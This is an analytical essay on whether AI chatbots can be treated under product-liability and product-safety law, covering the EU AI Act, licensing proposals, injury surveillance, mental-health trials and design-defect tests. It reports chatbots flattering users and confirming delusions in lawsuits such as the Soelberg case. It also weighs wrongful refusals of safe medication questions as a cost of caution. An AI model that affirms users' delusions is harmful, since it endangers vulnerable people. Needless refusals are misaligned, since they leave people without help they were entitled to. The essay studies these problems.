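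The chart cases suggest a better limit. Courts accepted that wrong information can make a technical tool defective when people buy it to rely on that information. A dosing calculator is such a tool, and so is Katrin's health app if the company offers it for questions about medicines. A general-purpose chatbot is closer to the encyclopedia, at least if its developer has not promoted it for medical use, and negligence law may suit it better. The father would then have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the error.

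A court that took this approach would have little reason to worry about restricting free debate. The correct dose of a children's painkiller, for example, is a fact that a judge can check on the label.

### Flattery that deepens a delusion

The lawsuit that Judge Seeborg allowed to continue concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who believed that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated this belief, and a related state lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". A Californian with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

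A chatbot's reply to a man who thinks he has a divine purpose appears to be content. It harms him through the meaning of its words, and the developer cannot fix the problem without changing what the chatbot says. There is also no reference, such as a product label, that gives the right answer to him.

But the words may come from a general tendency that the developer created. Developers often ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. People tend to like being agreed with, so this can produce a model that praises bad poems, endorses foolish business plans and confirms delusions. Each reply may be harmless on its own, but the fault appears when someone tests the model with many mistaken beliefs and counts how often it agrees.

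The companies' best answer is that the jury in such a case would be deciding which beliefs a chatbot may affirm. Many religious people think their lives have a divine purpose, and some people who say someone is spying on them are right. A novelist may want a chatbot to stay inside a paranoid character's world. A developer that feared large damages might train its chatbot to contradict anyone with unusual beliefs. Tone is also part of expression, and courts don't normally tell authors how warmly to address their readers.

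The plaintiffs can answer that they object to the chatbot's readiness to agree, not to any idea it expressed. If Soelberg had believed that his mother was protecting him, an overly agreeable chatbot would probably have confirmed that too. The developer can train a model to agree less readily without forbidding any subject or favoring any opinion. The judges in *Winter* worried that authors would stop writing, but no author would stop because a developer no longer rewarded flattery in training.

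The plaintiffs have the better argument if their evidence covers how the developer trained the model, how often the model agreed with false beliefs in tests, and what the company knew. Their case is weaker if they only read out the worst messages and ask the jury to condemn what the chatbot said. They will need those messages to show that the chatbot contributed to a death, but a judge could admit them for that purpose and still require evidence about the model's general behavior to prove a defect.

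## The view that AI needs a different kind of regime

Judges in the lawsuits over chatbots are being asked to decide whether a model is a product, a form of speech or a service. Some critics think legislators should write rules for AI that do not depend on the answer. They accept that software can be dangerous but consider product-safety law the wrong template for governing it. Much of their criticism concerns the EU's AI Act, which follows that template.

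### The AI Act as product-safety law

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the first draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety. The final Act kept this product-safety core. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, write that the Act treats AI systems as though they were elevators or children's toys.

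Suppose a company in Rotterdam sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes the software as high-risk because its purpose is hiring. The company must manage the software's risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee the system. The Act states these requirements in broad terms. For the details, the company can turn to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If the company follows them, it is presumed to comply, as it would be under the GPSR.

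The company then checks that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment, and adds the CE mark, which Europeans also see on toys and chargers. A digital mark is enough for software that customers use online. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can later inspect the system and order its withdrawal or recall.

The Rotterdam company does its own conformity assessment. According to Kaminski and Selbst, outside bodies assess AI systems that affect safety, while companies themselves certify those that affect fundamental rights.

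Late in drafting the AI Act, EU lawmakers added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which more than a thousand participants helped to draft. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

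The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for systems like the hiring software, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and, for the AI Office, the trade site ComplexDiscovery.

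| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's full enforcement role |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

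### A product without a stated purpose

The Rotterdam company can test its software because it knows what the software is for. It can run old applications through the software, compare the rankings with recruiters' judgments and count the errors. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act treats AI systems in general as products with a particular intended purpose, and that general-purpose AI does not readily fit this description. The same chatbot can rank applicants, plan a holiday and explain a blood test, and no single error rate describes its performance on all three tasks.

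The Act determines a system's purpose from what its provider says in the instructions, advertising and documentation, which gives providers a reason to say little. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed this problem in the draft Act's ban on manipulative systems. Few vendors would admit that they intended to manipulate anyone, and a vendor could try to avoid the ban by selling a general-purpose system for the customer to configure.

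Responsibility can also pass to a company poorly equipped to handle it. If a bakery uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, it has arguably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Article 25 of the Act could then give the bakery a provider's duties, even though it has never seen the model's training data.

Defenders of product law can reply that a rope, a kitchen knife and a laptop have no single purpose either. The GPSR's safety test already covers foreseeable use, and the AI Act's risk-management rules cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A chatbot developer can foresee questions about medicines because it can see that users ask them.

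The reply answers most of this criticism. The difficulty comes from how the AI Act sorts systems into high-risk and other uses, which lawmakers could change without abandoning product law. They have already done so in part by setting separate duties for general-purpose models. But nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might hurt people, as one could for a simple product like a rope. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) therefore argues that authorities will need other measures alongside product standards for such models.

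### Rights and technical standards

Kaminski and Selbst argue that product law accepts some level of harm, since it relies on measures such as recalls after a product is on sale, while the usual question under EU fundamental rights law is whether someone has violated a right. For example, a manufacturer can defend a toy by showing that it breaks very rarely, but an employer cannot defend discrimination against one applicant by showing that it treated the other 9,999 fairly. A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs makes a similar point about the AI Act's term "residual risk", which it calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The term refers to the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards and that the company may judge acceptable.

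The contrast is a little overstated, because courts often balance rights against other interests, and EU law lets employers justify some rules that put one group at a disadvantage. But a judge does that balancing in public, after hearing from the person affected, whereas under the AI Act a standards committee may do much of it.

The hiring software shows what such a committee might have to decide. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for jobs, and 60 of the younger and 40 of the older applicants meet the employer's criteria. If the software selects 90% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones in each group, its error rates are equal, but it selects 58 younger applicants and only 42 older ones. Software that selected equal numbers would have to make more mistakes about one of the groups. Standards requiring equal error rates and equal selection rates express different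 ideas of equality, and engineering cannot show which is right.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in 2021 that "the real rule-making" would happen in standardization. Standards are voluntary in theory, but following one is cheaper and safer for a company than interpreting the law itself. Consumer groups struggle to take part because the work is slow and technical, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that using standardization to make value judgments might plant a "constitutional bomb" under EU product law, because courts could decide that the Commission had unlawfully handed its rule-making power to private bodies.

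That has not happened so far, and the standards system has become somewhat more public. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public must have access to the ones in the case, including the standard for children's chemistry sets. The Commission can also reject an AI standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own specifications. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats rights-based standards as possible but not to be taken for granted, and calls for everyone with a stake in AI to help write them.

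Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the problem comes from combining product safety with fundamental rights. These are separate traditions of EU law with different structures, and the Act could fail if those who apply it ignore the differences. In an earlier summary of their argument, they compared the Act to a musical medley and warned that it might provide too little product safety and too little protection of fundamental rights.

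Kaminski and Selbst worry that the product regulators given a role under the Act know product safety better than fundamental rights. Finland, for example, planned to give a central role to its Transport and Communications Agency, which already supervised products. Kaminski and Selbst also note that the Act gives people no right to sue an AI provider, so fewer disputes about rights may reach the Court of Justice. Contrary to their account, the EU does have a common product liability law behind the Act, the New Product Liability Directive. But the directive excludes discrimination, so it would not help a job applicant rejected for discriminatory reasons.

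Defenders answer that other laws, including anti-discrimination law and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protect rights. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions and requires some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

Lawmakers could solve several of these problems by amending the Act, for example to add a right to sue. Governments can also choose a different authority, as Luxembourg and Malta did when they picked their data protection regulators. The idea of an acceptable residual risk is harder to change because product safety law depends on it. No ladder is perfectly safe, so the law has to set an acceptable level of risk. If lawmakers do not want to set one for discrimination, they need a different kind of law for it.

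### Harm without a defective product

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, lists the risks that worry him most. They include losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Few of the victims would be customers hurt by a product they had bought.

Product law can still cover harm to people who don't use the product. A pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with defective brakes, and the CPSC's test refers to injury to the public. Economic harm is harder to fit. If a company stops hiring junior accountants because a model does their work well, the accountants lose out even though the model has no defect. A safer model would not help them, so product law has nothing to correct.

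Other harms are too small or gradual for anyone to identify an injury. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the draft AI Act's ban on manipulation for requiring harm to an individual, since some harm builds up without any one serious event or falls on a group. The GPSR has the same limitation because an authority must connect a product to someone's health or safety.

Product law may also come too late to prevent a catastrophe, because it usually starts to apply when a company sells a product or puts it to use. Thieves might steal a model that can design a biological weapon from a developer that has used it only in its own laboratory. Under one of the AI Act's recitals, a model does not count as being on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

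The Act's duties on systemic risk show that lawmakers can add rules for catastrophes to a product law, but little in those rules comes from product-safety law.

### Approval and licensing

Medicines are the usual model for a stricter system. In the United States, a drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. It cannot sell the drug until the FDA agrees, based on clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for algorithms. Under such a system, the Rotterdam company would have to convince an official that its hiring software worked, instead of certifying its own product.

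Approval would prevent some harm that lawsuits can only compensate, but it also depends on a product having a defined purpose. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, and trials measure whether the drug does that. A general-purpose model has no such stated use, so an agency could test it for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but could not certify that it is safe and effective for everything people ask it to do.

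Licensing applies to the company rather than to each model. An authority would check a developer's security, staff and procedures, and could revoke its permission to build powerful models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system that September. A license can cover training and internal use, which come before any sale. But licensing favors established companies over newcomers that cannot afford the process, and revoking a license does not stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

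California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable ones), takes a lighter approach. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, but they don't need a state official to approve their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

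### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed going much further. The outline in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
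- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined administrative process.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before its developer could use it to build the next one.
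- Further rules would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The testing rule resembles approval for medicines or aircraft. Amodei had compared frontier models to airplanes in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The last two parts have no real counterpart in product law, under which a safety authority may ban a dangerous heater but does not tell the heating industry to improve its products more slowly.

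The outline would leave most ordinary harm to other laws. None of the listed tests would obviously catch the chatbot's advice about the charcoal grill or the health app's wrong answer to Katrin. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" existing product liability rules and saying that a company that follows the new rules should still be open to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

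Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's plans. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to the September essay by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. This is a reasonable objection because a leading company may benefit from rules that hold everyone in place, but it does not show that the rules are bad. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, finds the outline too weak and wants a pause in AI research and development while the United States seeks an international agreement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

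Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Of two professors Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

### How new a new regime would be

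Defenders of product law can argue that government approval for AI models would be a demanding form of product-safety law, and that critics who propose it object only to the weak version in the AI Act. Medicines and aircraft are also products, covered by the EU's strict liability rules, and governments approve them in advance because they are unusually dangerous. This argument is largely right about approval before release, but not about government control of internal training or of the industry's overall pace, because neither depends on whether a particular product is safe to sell.

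The defenders also argue that a regime with its own agency, tests and inspectors could easily take longer to set up than the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and its rules for hiring software will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. Yet lawmakers started from an existing template and could rely on existing authorities. US drug law developed over decades. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe. It did not require proof that they worked until 1962.

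## Can harm to the mind be treated as a product injury?

The CPSC counts only physical injury when it decides whether a product is dangerous. The European Commission also counts anxiety, depression and poor sleep.

An authority that agreed with the Commission would still have to detect this kind of harm, estimate how common it is and show that a product causes it. Safety agencies have decades of practice doing this for burns but very little for depression.

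### What hospitals record

The CPSC has collected data from emergency rooms through its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) since 1972. According to the CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020), a trained coder reads the record of every emergency visit at each participating hospital and enters the cases that involve a consumer product. Each entry includes up to two diagnoses, up to three products and a description of up to 400 characters. The hospitals are a random sample, so one case can represent up to 50 nationwide. The sample had 96 hospitals in 2020 and has roughly 70 now.

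The CPSC's injury tracking works well for burns. If a new heater starts burning people, coders in several cities will record the heater and the burn in the same entry, and CPSC analysts start checking new entries the same morning. Coders record any product associated with an injury, whether or not the product caused it, so the agency can notice a pattern before anyone can explain it.

The system is much less suited to mental harm. The manual defines injury as "damage to the body" from heat, mechanical force, electricity or chemicals, or from a lack of something essential such as oxygen. None of its 30 diagnosis codes is psychiatric. Coders can choose "other", and they must report illnesses and symptoms that begin with the use of a product, such as an asthma attack during a basketball game, so a panic attack set off by a talking toy might qualify. Depression that develops over months of conversation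 is unlikely to appear, because most people with depression don't go to an emergency room for it.

Suppose a 16-year-old arrives at a NEISS hospital after a suicide attempt that followed months of conversations with a chatbot. The coder must normally leave the case out, because the manual excludes suicide attempts by anyone over 12 unless a firearm was involved. If the patient were 11, the coder would report the attempt, but the entry would probably list only the object that injured the child. The chatbot would appear only if someone mentioned it to the hospital staff, the staff wrote it down, and the coder considered it a product.

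Some hospitals used to record self-harm at all ages under the All Injury Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supported from 2000. Of the 96 hospitals, 66 reported injuries of every kind, including suicide attempts. The program ended in April 2025 because of firings at the CDC, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI four months later. The CDC had still not restarted the program in July 2026, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records*.

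The CPSC (2026) is replacing NEISS with an automated system, NEISS-R, which it expects to be fully running by early 2027. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026) reports that a contractor will filter electronic records from 100 hospitals and that the CPSC will receive about 2 million records a year, up from 400,000. The contractor will also screen for suicide attempts. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026), Feldman said it was "certainly relevant" how many product-related injuries, such as carbon monoxide poisonings, are connected to intentional self-harm.

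More records will not help if none mentions a chatbot. KFF Health News warns that hospital staff may no longer learn which details the CPSC needs once the coders are gone. Doctors could improve the records simply by asking about chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, recommends asking patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose. The contractor will also keep patients' contact details for up to six months so that CPSC investigators can examine a few cases in depth, and those investigators could ask the same questions.

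### How many users show signs of distress

Chatbot companies can see many more signs of mental distress than hospitals can because they have the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the groups contain roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some users are in more than one group.

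OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had mental health experts review them, and estimated how often real conversations matched them. The company warns that rare events are hard to count because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is suicidal, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 999. It would also miss anyone who hides their distress.

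The figures measure how many ChatGPT users appear distressed, but not how many became distressed because of it. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. OpenAI could learn more about ChatGPT's effect by checking whether signs of distress became more or less common among the same users after it changed the model.

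Still, the numbers are a good reason to investigate, because a chatbot that made things even slightly worse for 1.2 million vulnerable people could do a great deal of harm. Many people also turn to chatbots for support without being in crisis. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year. About 4% did so daily.

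### What the trials found

The best way to study cause is a randomized trial, which assigns people to different conditions by chance and compares the results. Kirk and colleagues had the people in their survey talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model to behave like a warm friend towards some participants and like an impersonal tool towards others. They also assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or politics.

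The warmer chatbots had no detectable effect on participants' loneliness, social connections or emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being). But they did make participants more attached. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder chatbots.

People who discussed emotional matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. This may not be harm, because the people who discussed emotions had about the same emotional health as a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the people who discussed politics had better emotional health than that group. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had not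 assigned people to the two studies at random.

About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependence, though it is not a medical diagnosis. They estimated that combining a warm chatbot with emotional conversations produced one additional case of the pattern for every 11 people.

In another trial, described in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference remained two weeks later. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which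 may have influenced their answers.

Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI. This suggests that ChatGPT may increase loneliness because people use it instead of asking each other, whatever its answers contain. Filtering those answers would not fix that, and an authority could hardly recall a product because people find it a useful substitute for asking a colleague.

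In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot designed for friendship, or playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

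A three-week trial described in *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) gave people chatbots with different levels of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The trial's report, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), gives the main finding in its title. This kind of trial is especially useful to a regulator because it isolates a feature the developer can change. It can show that one version of a chatbot is worse than another, but not that using either is worse than using no chatbot.

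Researchers can also follow people who choose how much to use a chatbot, but these studies are weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less interaction with other people. That pattern could also arise if people who are already withdrawing from their friends turn to chatbots.

### Why trials miss the worst harm

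The most serious reports concern psychosis and suicide. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. According to the review *The Parallel Consultation*, "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and existing reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. A person becoming manic may sleep less and talk more, including to a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. In the case report that recommended asking patients about chatbots, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors but not the main cause.

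Ordinary trials are far too small to resolve this. Suppose again that a chatbot raises the number of serious mental-health crises from 10 to 15 a year per 100,000 users. In a four-week trial with 2,000 people, researchers would most likely see no crises. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need nearly 800,000 people in each group for a year. They also could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspected of encouraging suicide.

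Drug regulators have a similar problem with rare side effects and often use other methods. Researchers could compare people newly diagnosed with psychosis to similar people without it, and check how much each group had used chatbots before the first symptoms. They could also compare countries that get a new model at different times. If a model reached Canada two months before Australia, a rise in crises that started earlier in Canada would be evidence against the model, especially if the same pattern appeared with other releases.

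### Diagnosis as a threshold

The EU's New Product Liability Directive takes a position between the CPSC's and the Commission's. It allows compensation for psychological damage only if the damage is medically recognized. According to a recital, a medical professional must certify the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. The recital refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, a standard list of medical conditions.

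Depression can meet this threshold, but a bad week cannot, and neither can most of the effects in the trials, such as attachment and loneliness. A claim for psychosis doesn't require "AI-associated psychosis" to be recognized as a new disease, because psychosis is already a recognized condition and the chatbot's role in causing it is a separate question. The threshold protects companies from claims over hurt feelings and gives courts a familiar kind of evidence, since doctors routinely diagnose depression.

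A safety authority could borrow the threshold, but it would have to look at whole populations, so it shouldn't dismiss a small average effect just because it would be trivial for any one person. Suppose the 5% of people with the worst emotional health qualify for a diagnosis of depression. If everyone's emotional health fell by 0.06 standard deviations, about 5.7% would qualify, or six or seven more people per 1,000. Real effects are rarely so even, and the difference of that size in the British trial may not have been harm at all.

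### Suicide as a physical injury

Another middle position is to keep the CPSC's rule and count suicide as a physical harm. American law defines a risk of injury to include a risk of death, and does not say that the danger must reach the body directly. In their January letter to Feldman, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, three Democratic senators mentioned parents who had testified about children who died after talking with chatbots. Feldman's requirement that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" cause the harm would still be an obstacle.

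This approach avoids arguments about which feelings count as harm, but it makes cause harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which ends other people's responsibility for the death, although they make exceptions. An authority would find cause easier to prove than a family would, because it could show that a chatbot increases the risk across many users without proving what caused a particular death.

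The approach also makes an odd distinction. If a chatbot worsens a man's delusions, a broken ankle from running from imagined pursuers counts as a physical injury, but six months in a psychiatric hospital does not.

### What an authority would need

An authority can act against a heater before anyone is burned, by measuring the temperature of the casing and comparing it with the temperatures known to burn skin. It could test a chatbot in a similar way, by running conversations with simulated users in distress and having clinicians grade them. OpenAI already does something similar. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental-health situations and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. An authority's tests should include long conversations, because the harm in the case reports develops gradually.

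That level of agreement is too low for an authority to act on every answer that some clinicians dislike, but it could act on failures that nearly all clinicians would condemn, such as encouraging a user who has described a suicide plan. Clinical judgment should be enough there, without a trial, because the possible harm is death and there is no good reason for a chatbot to behave that way.

A claim that a chatbot causes depression or anxiety needs more evidence. An authority should want a randomized comparison of chatbot versions in which one worsens symptoms on a clinical scale, and health records showing more new diagnoses among people who were well before they started using it. Researchers would need the developer's records of who used which version and how much, under strong privacy protections. No study described here comes close to providing all of this.

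EU authorities have more room to act before the evidence is complete. The European Commission tells businesses to take the precautionary principle into account, which means taking precautions when there is reason to doubt a product is safe for human health. An authority could therefore ask a developer what it did after its own data suggested that a new version was worsening vulnerable users' mental health.

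## What is a defect in a system that behaves probabilistically?

A chatbot can harm someone without being defective. Knives, ladders and medicines injure people every day, and most of them have no defect. Courts and regulators have several tests for whether a product is defective, but these are harder to apply to a model that can give one person a good answer and the next person dangerous advice when both ask the same question.

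### The tests

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, the design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which *Operational Agency* (2026) calls dominant, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm. The Restatement also requires that leaving out the alternative make the product "not reasonably safe".

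*Operational Agency* traces the risk-utility test to a formula by Judge Learned Hand. Under the formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, a company should install a $1 million filter that would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, because the expected loss is $5 million. The test is therefore close to negligence, although lawyers call product liability "strict".

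California uses both tests, and its version of risk-utility helps plaintiffs. Under the state's jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, once the injured person shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's costs and disadvantages would have been.

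For recalls and reporting, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) has its own definition of a defect, a "fault, flaw, or irregularity" that makes a product weak or inadequate or causes it to fail. As with the sharp knife, a risky product is not defective if its usefulness outweighs the risk and both come from the same feature. The agency considers how useful and necessary the product is, the nature of the risk, who is exposed to it, how obvious it is, whether the warnings are adequate, and whether consumers misuse the product in foreseeable ways. It also considers its own experience and court decisions.

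For a compulsory recall, the defect must also amount to a substantial product hazard. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* lists three factors: the pattern of defect, the number of defective products, and the severity of the risk. Its words "or otherwise" allow for others. Under the CPSC's rule, any one factor can be enough. The pattern of defect includes the source of the defect and the conditions in which it appears. A risk is severe if the possible injury is serious, likely, or both.

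In the EU, Article 7 of the New Product Liability Directive makes a product defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The recitals explain that this means what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person is. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after launch. If a health app learns from its users and its advice gets worse in the sixth month, a court must consider that deterioration. Unlike the Restatement, the directive does not require the claimant to show an alternative design.

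### Design or manufacture?

A bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect because it differs from the bottle the company meant to make. But a copy of a model that gives a bad answer is identical to every other copy, and it would have answered most people safely. The randomness is also part of the design. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks among them partly at random, and the developer decides how much randomness to allow.

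A plaintiff could instead treat each answer as a separate unit, like a bottle from a production line that cracks one in 200,000. Dangerous medical advice would then count as a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the developer's published description of how the model should behave. The developer would be liable for every such answer, however careful the developer had been. *Law Proofing the Future* considers strict liability modelled on manufacturing defects a viable option for AI.

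Treating a model's departure from its developer's description of good behavior as a manufacturing defect would help injured users, but it stretches the category. An inspector can check a bottle against the bottler's exact measurements, whereas the developer's description is an aim that no model fully meets. A bottler can also throw away a cracked bottle, but a developer has to change the model for everyone, which makes the failure look more like a design defect.

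Ramakrishnan thinks "design" is sometimes the wrong word too. Training is an automated process of trial and error, so developers discover a model's weights rather than design them. He argues that if the complaint is that a developer tested too little, discussing an alternative design will confuse jurors. He prefers negligence law, which lets jurors ask directly how much testing a careful developer would have done. The National Law Review reports a related objection, that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming.

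These objections don't rule out a design claim. A plaintiff can propose different training data, a filter or a lookup in a medical database without explaining any individual model weight. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* takes this approach to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT told a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. The paper attributes the fault to the lack of any design constraint that would have prevented the answer.

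### An invented example

Suppose people have 100 million conversations about medication with a chatbot each month, and the developer releases an update that makes the model more cautious. The figures in this example are invented, but the volume is plausible. Gringras's *Defensive AI* cites OpenAI's figure of 40 million people asking ChatGPT health questions every day.

| | Before the update | After the update |
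|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 1 in 200,000 (500 a month) | 1 in 1,000,000 (100 a month) |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.5% (500,000 a month) | 2% (2 million a month) |

A wrongful refusal occurs when the model declines a question it could have answered safely. Each month, the update prevents 400 dangerous answers and adds 1.5 million refusals, or 3,750 for each dangerous answer prevented. If one in ten of those answers would have caused a serious injury, the update prevents 40 injuries. It would still do more harm than good if more than 1 in 37,500 of the extra refusals led to an equally serious injury, perhaps because someone who was refused an answer guessed a dose.

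The update changes little under the consumer-expectations test. Few people expect that following a confident answer about their medicine will poison them, and a jury would hear about one harmful answer whether it was one of 500 or one of 100. The developer could reply that ordinary consumers know chatbots make mistakes, but that reply is weaker if the developer promoted the chatbot for health questions. The refusals hardly matter under this test, since a user who is refused an answer gets less help but usually no unsafe advice.

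Under the risk-utility test, someone injured before the update would argue that the cautious version was a reasonable alternative design. US federal courts generally don't admit a later improvement as evidence that the earlier product was defective, but they may admit it as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. The developer would cite the 1.5 million extra refusals as a disadvantage of the cautious version. In California, where the developer has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, it would have a weaker case if nobody knew how much harm those refusals did.

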